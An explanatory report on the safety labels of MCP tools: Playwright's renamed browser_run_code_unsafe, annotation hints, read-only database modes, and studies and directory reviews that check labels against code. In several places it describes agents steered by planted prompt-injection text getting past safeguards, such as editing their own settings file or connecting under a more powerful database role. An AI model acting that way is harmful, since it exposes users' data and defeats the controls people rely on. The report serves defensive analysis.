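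How much a read-only mode protects depends on where the check is made. A server might search each statement for words such as "delete", or allow only statements that begin as reads. Both methods check only the statement's text, so they can miss changes made by code the statement calls. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, a statement that begins as a read can call a stored function that changes rows. A server can also remove its writing tools from the list, but this does little if the general query tool still accepts every statement.

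Connecting under a database role that has no write permission is more reliable. The database then rejects any attempted change, whichever tool sent the statement and however the model phrased it. This follows the rule that PinchTab's flaw suggests, of placing the check at the capability. It also still works when the server's own code has mistakes.

However, a read-only role protects the database only if the agent can't use a more powerful one. If a shell tool can read the application's ordinary database password, the agent can connect under that more powerful role and bypass the read-only restriction. If the database contains a table of access tokens, the agent's role must also be unable to read that table.

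### Who can change the setting

OpenClaw keeps its browser settings in a file in the user's home folder. An agent with an unrestricted shell runs under the user's account, so it could probably edit the file and turn `evaluate` back on. The setting therefore gives much less protection against an agent steered by an attacker than against one that follows its instructions. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing Claude Code's own settings. OpenClaw's file would need similar protection, for instance by running the agent's commands under a separate account.

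An organisation-wide setting works only if it overrides the employee's own choice and is stored where neither the employee nor the agent can change it. Some products let administrators distribute settings through device-management software, which many companies already use to configure their computers.

Anthropic's configuration for its desktop application, Claude Desktop, can reach computers in this way. One setting controls desktop extensions, which are installable packages that can add local MCP servers. Anthropic has changed the setting's default from on to off, so extensions no longer load unless someone enables them. This better protects companies that had never considered the setting, though any employee who relied on an extension will have seen it stop working after the update. The change alone doesn't stop employees from enabling extensions again, which depends on whether the administrator's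 value takes precedence.

An enforced setting may still leave exceptions open, as Claude Code's unlocked list of programs that run outside the sandbox does.

A setting in one host also doesn't apply in another. If a company blocks browser_run_code_unsafe in its approved coding agent, an employee can connect the same Playwright server to a different agent and use the tool there. To prevent that, the company would have to control which programs employees can install, or remove the tool from the server.

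## What can a label on an unsafe tool tell a client?

A company that blocks browser_run_code_unsafe by name relies on a label that Playwright's developers have already changed once. In MCP, a tool's author can put a warning in its name, description or annotations. The client, the part of the host that talks to the server, receives all three before the first call. But each has a different main reader, so a warning in one place may never reach the person or program that could act on it.

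### Who reads the name, the description and the annotations

Developers type a tool's name into lists of permitted and forbidden tools, and the model includes it in every call to the tool. Since the July 2026 revision, calls sent to a server over the web also carry the name in a header. Model Context Protocol explains that a gateway, a program that checks traffic on its way to the server, can use this header to permit or refuse a call without reading the rest. The tool's description and annotations remain in the tool list and are not sent with the call.

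Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should have at most 128 characters and no spaces, which leaves little room for an explanation. The user may not see the name, because a server can also supply a human-readable title. Under the protocol's schema, a host should display that title instead. If the title omits the word "unsafe", the user who has to approve the call may never see it.

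A tool's description has room for whole sentences, but its main reader is the model. A model that reads a warning there may choose a click instead of a script. The warning is little help against prompt injection, because the planted text may contain instructions to call a particular tool.

Annotations are useful to the host's code, which can check a true-or-false value without interpreting language. The host can base fixed rules on them, but only rules about the four things they describe.

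### The renaming of browser_run_code

Playwright's tool for running code in the server process used to be called browser_run_code. Glama's *browser_run_code*, a directory entry that preserves the old version, shows the tool's full description as "Run Playwright code snippet". This description omitted the fact that the code ran outside the web page, although the annotations already marked the tool as destructive.

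Around May 2026, version 0.0.72 of playwright-mcp renamed the tool to browser_run_code_unsafe to make the "sandbox-escape implication explicit", according to the release notes republished in NewReleases' *microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.72*. In a sandbox escape here, the caller's code gets out of the restricted context in which it starts and can use the rest of the server process. The developers also rewrote the tool's description, adding "Unsafe: executes arbitrary JavaScript in the Playwright server process and is RCE-equivalent", as reproduced in Glama's *browser_run_code_unsafe*.

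The release put no new restriction on the tool. Its only other change to the tool was a bug fix that stops certain errors in the caller's code from crashing the server. The bug is a small confirmation that this code runs in the server process.

Specialists could recognise the tool's risk without the new name. On 13 March, Snyk's *playwright-browser-run-code* (2026), an audit by a security company, gave its worst rating to a skill (a package of instructions for an agent) built around the tool under its old name, because the skill ran any JavaScript supplied to it, though it contained nothing malicious itself. A security note on the website Mythos also refers to an earlier report of a sandbox escape in the tool. That report may have prompted the renaming, but the release notes don't mention it. The new name therefore mostly helps people who see only a list of tools and would otherwise take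 browser_run_code for one more browser action.

"Unsafe" still doesn't tell a client where the code runs. PolicyLayer, a vendor of controls for agents' tools, has a page titled *browser_run_code_unsafe* that rates the tool as high risk but mistakenly explains that it runs code "in the browser", when the warning concerns the user's computer. The dangers the page lists, such as stolen credentials and altered pages, would apply equally to browser_evaluate.

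The developers' documentation weakens the warning further. It still recommends the tool for half of the common jobs in its table, and Playwright's overview of tools describes it only as "Execute a Playwright code snippet". The first example on Playwright's page about running code uses the tool to read a counter on a to-do list, although the table on the same page recommends narrow tools for reading text. A developer who copies that example gives an agent access to the whole computer.

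### Forks that kept the old name

Playwright's MCP server is open source, and other people publish forks, which are copies they maintain separately. A fork gets the new name only when its maintainer adopts it. In late May 2026, Glama's *browser_run_code* entry for Cloudflare's fork still had the old name and the bare description, though Cloudflare may not have caught up yet because the release was so recent. In June, Glama still listed the old name for one smaller derived server, while another had both the new name and the warning. A company that blocks the tool by name therefore has to list both names.

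The warning would also mean something different on Cloudflare's fork. Cloudflare's guide to Playwright MCP has users deploy the server on Cloudflare Workers, which runs programs on Cloudflare's machines. Code that escaped the web page there would reach a process at Cloudflare rather than the files on the user's laptop. It might still find logins and tokens, but a host can't tell from the words "RCE-equivalent" whose computer is at risk.

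A host should not rely on Glama's scores for how well tool descriptions disclose behaviour to find good labels, because the scores differ more between copies of the same text than between the text with a warning and the text without one. The official tool received four out of five both before and after the developers added the warning. Cloudflare's fork received three for the same bare description, and a derived server received five for the same warning.

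### Can a host use a hint it doesn't trust?

Tool names and descriptions are free text, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has annotations that its designers intended programs to act on. The designers disagreed early about whether programs should do so. MCP's maintainers recount in a March 2026 blog post that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised the problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

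As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. One of the official code libraries is closer to Hosmer's position. Its reference page, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

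The compromise depends on whether a client can tell trusted servers from untrusted ones. The maintainers would like companies to give their own internal servers more weight than one found on the internet. But they concede that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Under that rule, a client accepts a server's labels on its own tools even if the user installed the server a minute ago.

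The default values strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. Each default assumes the worst, so a label gives the host new information only if it claims that a tool is safer than the default. A dishonest server operator has every reason to make that claim. A warning would be easier to believe, because a false one would only lead to an unnecessary question for the user. But the host should already assume that a tool from a stranger's server is destructive, so setting destructiveHint to true adds information only if the host ignores the defaults. The maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

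So the existing hints are nearly useless to a careful host when they come from an untrusted server. If the host trusts the server, it can let tools marked read-only run without asking, which can spare the user many approval prompts.

### Prompts and policy engines

The maintainers say the most common use of annotations is to trigger confirmation prompts. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent calls a tool marked destructive, the host can first show what the tool is about to delete. This use is still uncommon, since the flag changes nothing on almost every host that Yao and colleagues examined.

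Annotations can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call. For example, the maintainers describe a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. The engine can tolerate some wrong hints if it checks them against other information, such as which server supplied the tool.

Annotations had almost no other uses when the maintainers wrote. No MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in an approval prompt. The closest feature in use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on. The maintainers attribute the uneven adoption partly to a split among MCP's users. They say developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than exist.

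A label doesn't make a model better at resisting planted text, and it doesn't stop a tool from doing anything. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out needs a sandbox or network controls. A label also can't reflect the session's other tools, so the host has to take those into account.

After a narrow tool returns text from an unknown website, the host can treat the session as tainted and require approval for any later call that might send data out. With browser_evaluate, that approval step comes too late, because a single call can both read the data and send it out.

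### Labelling browser_evaluate

Suppose a careful developer wants to label browser_evaluate correctly. Playwright's examples for this tool include a function that returns the page's title and another that returns the size of the window. Both only read, so readOnlyHint might seem to be true. But a server attaches the hint to the tool, and it covers every call the tool accepts. Let A be the set of all arguments the tool accepts. Then

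readOnlyHint may be true only if, for every a in A, the call with argument a changes nothing.

For browser_evaluate, A contains every JavaScript function a caller might write, including one that deletes a customer's record, so the hint must be false. The worst function in A also determines the other three hints. For comparison, the table applies the same reasoning to browser_click and browser_run_code_unsafe.

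| Hint | Reason | browser_click | browser_evaluate | browser_run_code_unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Some calls change data | false | false | false |
| destructiveHint | Some calls delete data | true | true | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call may, for example, place a second order | false | false | false |
| openWorldHint | The open page may belong to anyone | true | true | true |

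The published labels that can be compared are consistent with this. Glama's entry for `browser_evaluate` in a copy of Playwright's server labels the tool as destructive and not read-only. The official entry for `browser_run_code_unsafe` labels that tool as destructive and open-world.

All three columns are the same, and they match the defaults a host would assume if the developer had set no flags. The four flags allow ten meaningful combinations, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest, but all three tools have the same one. A host that prompts the user before every destructive, open-world call would give the same prompt for a click on "next page" as for a program that can read the user's files.

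None of the flags records where the code runs. The closest is openWorldHint, which covers "external" access, and the maintainers note that "external" can mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network. Both JavaScript tools can contact outside websites, so the flag is true for both on either reading. Unlike the other tool, browser_run_code_unsafe can also access the machine it runs on, but that machine isn't external on either reading. A host can therefore only tell the two tools apart by their names or descriptions.

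The hints are more informative for narrower tools. For example, a developer could truthfully set readOnlyHint to true for a tool that returned only the computed styles of a chosen element, and a host that trusted the server could let the tool run without asking. The label would be better because the developer had changed the set A.

### Proposals for new annotations

In March 2026 the maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Three would each add one flag (trustedHint, secretHint or unsafeOutputHint). Of the two broader proposals, one covers trust and the sensitivity of data, and the other is a "comprehensive" set for governance and user interfaces. In April, some of the protocol's contributors formed an interest group to consider such ideas together, though it can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*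 lists the two broader proposals as drafts, along with one on checks before a call and one on model preferences.

By early October, none of the seven proposals had become part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, contains no new tool annotation. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October, includes none of the seven. The group's charter also leaves open whether annotations should be able to change from one call to the next, and whether tool results, as well as tool definitions, should carry them.

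Labels on data could help a host detect when private information is about to go somewhere public. A Microsoft developer, kapil8811, submitted a trial library for the proposal on trust and sensitivity in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It lets servers declare, for instance, that data is medical or financial, where it goes and how severe the outcome of a call could be. But a label on a tool's result would not cover data that a function sends straight out of a web page.

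The worst action a tool can take determines its label. Checks before a call address this problem by letting the host ask about that call alone. A database server might then report that one query only reads data and that another deletes a table. For JavaScript, the server would have to predict what a function will do from its text, which the command checkers of coding agents often fail to do. The host would also have to trust the server's answer, just as it has to trust the server's label.

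A tool is broad when its argument is code, but none of the seven proposals is named for that property. A flag for it would do fairly well on the questions the maintainers published for judging new annotations. The first is what a host would do differently. A host that saw this flag could show the user the full code, send the code to a classifier, or refuse to connect the tool outside a sandbox. Another is whether a flag is useful when the host doesn't trust the server. This one would be, because it would make a host more careful than it is by default, and if a server left it out, the host would be no worse off than now.

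Playwright's developers could try a new label field without waiting for a revision of MCP. The protocol already lets a server attach its own extra fields to a tool, and the maintainers suggest testing ideas there first, although ordinary hosts will ignore fields they don't support. A true-or-false flag would give browser_evaluate and browser_run_code_unsafe the same label, since both take code. To distinguish them, the field would have to name where the code runs, such as the web page, the server process or a database.

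## How is a label checked against what the tool does?

A field naming where code runs would help a host only if servers filled it in correctly. MCP doesn't verify the labels servers attach to their tools, so any check has to come from outside the protocol. Such a check can test whether a tool has a label, whether the label is true, and whether it covers the worst the tool can do.

An accurate label can still leave out the worst thing a tool can do. The MCP server Markdownify has a tool described as "Convert a webpage to markdown" (Markdown is a simple text format), which it does. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a vulnerable tool. An early version barely checked the address it received, so an attacker who could steer the model could make the tool fetch private pages that only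 the server's own machine could reach. A host could not have learned of this risk from the description.

Different methods answer different questions:

| Method | Is there a label? | Is it true? | Does it cover the worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census of declarations | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Comparison of description with code | Yes | Usually, if the server runs the code examined | Only for effects visible in the code |
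| Test run | No answer | One bad call can disprove it | Only if the tester tries the worst call |
| Directory review | Yes | Depends on the tests behind it | Depends on the directory's rules |
| Rating from the description alone | Yes | No answer | Shows only whether the text mentions a risk |

### Counting the labels

The largest census is in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which used a snapshot of the official MCP registry taken on 27 July. Of the registry's 18,688 servers, 9,234 had a web address the researchers could query, and 4,838 of those returned at least one tool. The researchers recorded whether each of the four annotations was true, false or missing for each of the 98,291 tools, but they didn't call any of the tools.

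They left out the other 9,454 servers because querying them would have required running their code. Playwright's server usually runs on the user's own computer, so the census is a poor guide to tools like browser_run_code_unsafe.

One publisher distorts the totals. It supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), and every one of them has all four annotations set. By subtraction, about 80% of its tools have the same four values, which suggests that a template set them.

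| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| destructiveHint set, and the tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Servers set destructiveHint, the one flag about damage, on 65.8% of all tools, but most of these tools are marked read-only, which makes the flag meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructiveHint that applies, and 3.1% are marked as destructive. The last two figures barely change without the largest publisher.

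The 3.1% counts only tools marked as destructive, so it is not the share of tools that can destroy something. It leaves out unlabelled tools, which a host should treat as destructive, and tools whose servers wrongly set the flag to false, which a census can't detect. Yao and colleagues estimated from source code that 70% of destructive tools neither ask for confirmation nor carry the mark. If remote servers are similar, the 3.1% leaves out most of their destructive tools.

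Annotations were rarer in the sample of Shi, Fu and colleagues, who connected to 100 popular servers from GitHub and collected 1,856 tools. Only 325 of the tools (17.5%) had any. The researchers also classified the tools' descriptions. About 65% stated only the basic function, and another 28% added conditions of use, such as what input the tool needs. Just 7.00% were "security-aware", meaning they included a security restriction, guidance against misuse or a limit on access. The classification does not measure whether this text is accurate. Tools outside the 7.00% are not necessarily poorly labelled, because many harmless tools need no security warning.

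### Comparing descriptions with code

To find out whether a description is true, someone has to look at the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They distinguish what a tool does from the effects it has on its surroundings. Let F be the functions that the description claims and F′ those that the code performs, and let E and E′ be the claimed and actual effects. The description is inconsistent with the code if

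F ≠ F′ or E′ ⊄ E.

The described functions must match the tool's actual functions exactly, so a description fails if it lists a function the tool lacks or omits one it has. For effects, a description fails only if it omits one, so a description that warns of a file change the tool never makes would still pass.

The researchers' program, DCIChecker, first collects what the model would see, which is the tool's name, input schema and description. It then gathers the tool's code, including helper functions up to three calls deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions. A language model compares the two without running the code. It answers one prompt about whether they are consistent and another about whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it makes a decision from a third prompt containing both arguments.

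The double question matters because the model's answer depends heavily on the wording. The researchers checked 400 tools by hand and found 197 real mismatches. The first prompt alone caught 47% of them, while the second caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97.5%, with 4% of its alarms false. Four ordinary security scanners each flagged between 5 and 50 of the 197 mismatches, since they are designed to find other problems.

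DCIChecker probably caught less than 97.5% of the mismatches in the whole collection. It had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools, but only about one in nine tools overall. The researchers found five mismatches among the 200 unflagged tools in the sample. At that rate, the collection's 15,123 unflagged tools would contain about 380, and DCIChecker would have caught about 83% of all mismatches. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

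DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the collection and 11.2% of the tools that had a description. Another 2,170 tools had no description. DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which servers they install.

The comparison didn't include annotations, so the study can't show how many readOnlyHints are false. It also checked published code, which may differ from what the operator of a remote server is running. A broad tool can also pass easily, because "Runs any JavaScript function in the open page" is a consistent description of an evaluate endpoint.

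### Which mismatches hide a danger?

Of the flagged tools, 75.2% had a mismatch in their function and 24.8% had undeclared side effects. The most common kind of problem, at 35.4%, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues give real examples of the different kinds, six of which appear below.

| What the description claims | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
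| Finds local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates | A wrong answer |
| Processes "some data" | Puts two inputs into a fixed sentence | A failed task |
| Repeats a message | Also returns a secret key from the server | A leaked credential |
| Converts a local PDF to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | The file leaves the computer |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves | Submits it without asking | An unapproved order |
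| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any statement and saves the changes | Lost or altered salary records |

The first two tools waste the user's time, and the other four hide something dangerous. The paper's categories don't follow this division. It counts both the exchange tool and the salary database as overclaimed functions, because each description listed a safeguard that the code lacked. Overstating a feature usually leads to a failed task, but a user who relies on a missing safeguard may drop a check of their own. The category of undeclared side effects includes minor ones, such as leaving temporary files on the disk. So neither 24.8% nor 75.2% is the share of dangerous mismatches, which the paper doesn't report.

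Developers may overclaim by accident, for example by describing a feature they haven't finished. They also have a reason to make descriptions attractive. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let models choose between servers that did the same job. The models chose a server whose description met the researchers' quality standard 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Accuracy is part of that standard, but a model given only the description can't judge whether it is accurate.

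### A database tool described as read-only

Suppose a server has a tool that takes a database query, and its developer has set readOnlyHint to true. The caller can write any query, so the label is true only if something stops every query that would change data. A text check in the server, a read-only transaction, or the database role might do this.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) used a text check in its server for PostgreSQL, and in September 2026 it disclosed that the check could fail. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker who planted text in content the agent processed might have been able to run operating-system commands on the database's host machine, if the customer managed that machine. A tool presented as read-only could therefore have served as a shell and done far more damage than changing a row. Version 1.1.7 fixed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* records another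 database server that didn't properly enforce its read-only mode.

PostgreSQL can open a transaction, a group of statements it handles as a unit, in read-only mode. The database itself then refuses writes, but the mode is only a setting. In *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, a message to PostgreSQL's developers, Arye objects that an AI could switch it off "in all kinds of clever ways" through the queries it writes.

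Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL had a flaw of this kind. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* reported in August 2025 that a caller could get past the server's read-only restriction and run any statement. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's article, explains that the server put each query in a read-only transaction but never checked whether the input held more than one statement. The article misdates Datadog's report to 2026, so it isn't the most careful source, but its explanation fits Arye's objection. The article also reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand got past the read-only modes of 14 database servers in July 2026.

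Anthropic had already withdrawn its server when Datadog published its report, but people were still downloading one version about 21,000 times a week. Neither the withdrawal nor the report would have changed the label on copies already installed.

Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a setting that can keep a database connection read-only until it closes. Google calls the setting more robust than PostgreSQL's standard options and suggests it for MCP tools, but it is off by default.

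The third possible safeguard is a role without write permission. In another advisory on a PostgreSQL server, AWS (2026) says the strongest control is a role with only the necessary privileges. Arye finds such roles cumbersome to set up, which helps explain why people look for a setting instead.

| What enforces "read-only" | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Text check in the server | The check misjudges a query |
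| Read-only transaction | A query ends the transaction or changes the setting |
| Session locked as read-only | Nobody turns the lock on |
| Role without write permission | The user connects with a more powerful role |

The user sets the database role by choosing which login to enter, and the role isn't part of the server's code. The same server with the same label can therefore be read-only in one company but not in another. Neither a census nor a comparison with the code can establish whether the label is true in a particular installation.

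A tester can check a read-only label on a particular installation by sending two requests. The first is a query that should work, and the second is a write command that would change no rows in a test table. If the database accepts the write command, the label is false for that installation. If the command is refused, the tester still has to find out what refused it. A refusal from the check on the query's text shows only that the check blocked this one attempt, whereas a missing-permission error from the database shows that the database role lacks that right. The tester should repeat the test after any change to the server or the role.

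### What the directories require

Users often find servers through a directory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both review the labels of servers in theirs. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* requires developers to set destructiveHint to true if a tool can cause an irreversible outcome, "even in only select modes" or through an indirect side effect. The rule covers the worst case, so a tool that runs any JavaScript function has to set destructiveHint to true. The rule for readOnlyHint is just as strict, since a tool that writes a log doesn't count as read-only. That would exclude a weather tool that records each query.

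Developers also have to explain in writing why each annotation fits the tool, but the explanation can't replace the annotation. If the server marks a tool as not read-only, a note calling it "functionally read-only" doesn't change that.

Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and either readOnlyHint or destructiveHint. Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always prompts the user for tools labelled destructive. Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write through a web API, even if its description explains which operations are safe. The developer has to split it, which makes a truthful label more informative. Tools that accept free-form queries can still enter the directory if their descriptions name the API they use.

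Anthropic and OpenAI define "destructive" differently. Anthropic asks developers to apply the label to tools that modify or delete data, while OpenAI reserves it for irreversible outcomes. A tool that renames a project would be destructive under Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's, since the user can change the name back. A developer who submits one server to both directories may be unable to label such a tool correctly for both, and a host that reads the label can't tell which definition the developer followed.

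| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Automated scans or manual review, with test cases from the developer | Automatic scan |
| Further testing | Investigation after user reports | Functional test of each tool, for "Verified" listings only |
| Later checks | Regular comparison of tool definitions | Ongoing reviews |

By default, Anthropic lists a server as a "Community" connector after the automatic scan. Reviewers test the tools only if Anthropic selects the server for Verified status, but the tools run the same way under either label. If a false readOnlyHint got through the scan, Claude could therefore skip the confirmation step for a tool that no reviewer had tested.

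Even a functional test mainly shows that a tool works. Anthropic's criterion is that every tool returns a successful response to valid input. Suppose one valid call in 1,000 deletes something. A reviewer who makes 50 random calls has a 95% chance of never seeing a deletion (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Reading the code or deliberately trying the dangerous options would be more likely to reveal the problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject servers over their labels. In its answers to developers, Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations, which a program can detect without knowing what the tool does. OpenAI lists both incorrect and missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In a forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes OpenAI's reason for a rejection, that annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior", so OpenAI's review sometimes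 goes beyond checking that labels exist. Neither company's rules give a figure for false labels that pass review.

Approval also applies to a tool's definition, but the code behind it can change at any time. OpenAI regularly fetches each server's list of tools and compares it with the published version. It holds back new or altered definitions until they pass automated checks, and removes deleted tools at once. But calls go to the developer's live server, and OpenAI keeps no copy of its code. A developer may change that code without a new review as long as the change "preserves the published contract". The developer initially judges whether it does. Anthropic's policy requires descriptions to match the actual functionality precisely, even after listing, but a code update may break this rule without changing the definition.

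### Ratings made from descriptions alone

The directory Glama scores far more tools than human reviewers could test. punkpeye (2026) introduced the score's six dimensions in *Tool Definition Quality Score (TDQS)*, and Shree explains the procedure in *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*. A program first extracts simple facts, such as the number of arguments, and disqualifies tools without a description. A language model then gives the definition one to five points on each dimension and justifies every score. Shree notes in the slides that the score covers the "Tool definition - not behavior".

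Behavioural transparency measures how much a tool's description discloses about side effects and risks, and makes up 20% of the total score. It does not measure whether the description is accurate, so a tool could score five with a detailed but entirely false account. The average tool scores 2.90 on this dimension, the lowest of the six, and 46.1% of tools score below 3, so descriptions often leave out consequences.

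A high score doesn't mean that a tool is safe, either. Glama gives browser_run_code_unsafe five points for purpose and conciseness, four for behaviour, and three for the other dimensions. With Shree's weights, that comes to

0.25 × 5 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 3 = 3.9.

The top tier starts at 3.5, so a tool equivalent to remote code execution earns an A. That grade is reasonable because it scores wording, and Playwright's developers now disclose the danger clearly. But a user who mistook it for a safety rating would conclude that the tool is safe.

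Risk ratings based on descriptions have the same limit. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a program called MCPSec predicts from a tool's metadata how planted text could reach the model through the tool. People who saw only that metadata judged that it supported 86.7% of the program's labels for how easily an attacker could control the tool's source. This shows that the labels were plausible, but a false description would mislead both the program and the people, so the paper also compares the labels with source code. A rating from metadata can help reviewers decide which tools to examine first.

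To save money, Glama rescores a tool only when the fingerprint of its definition changes. A developer can therefore change everything the tool does without changing its grade, as long as the definition stays the same.
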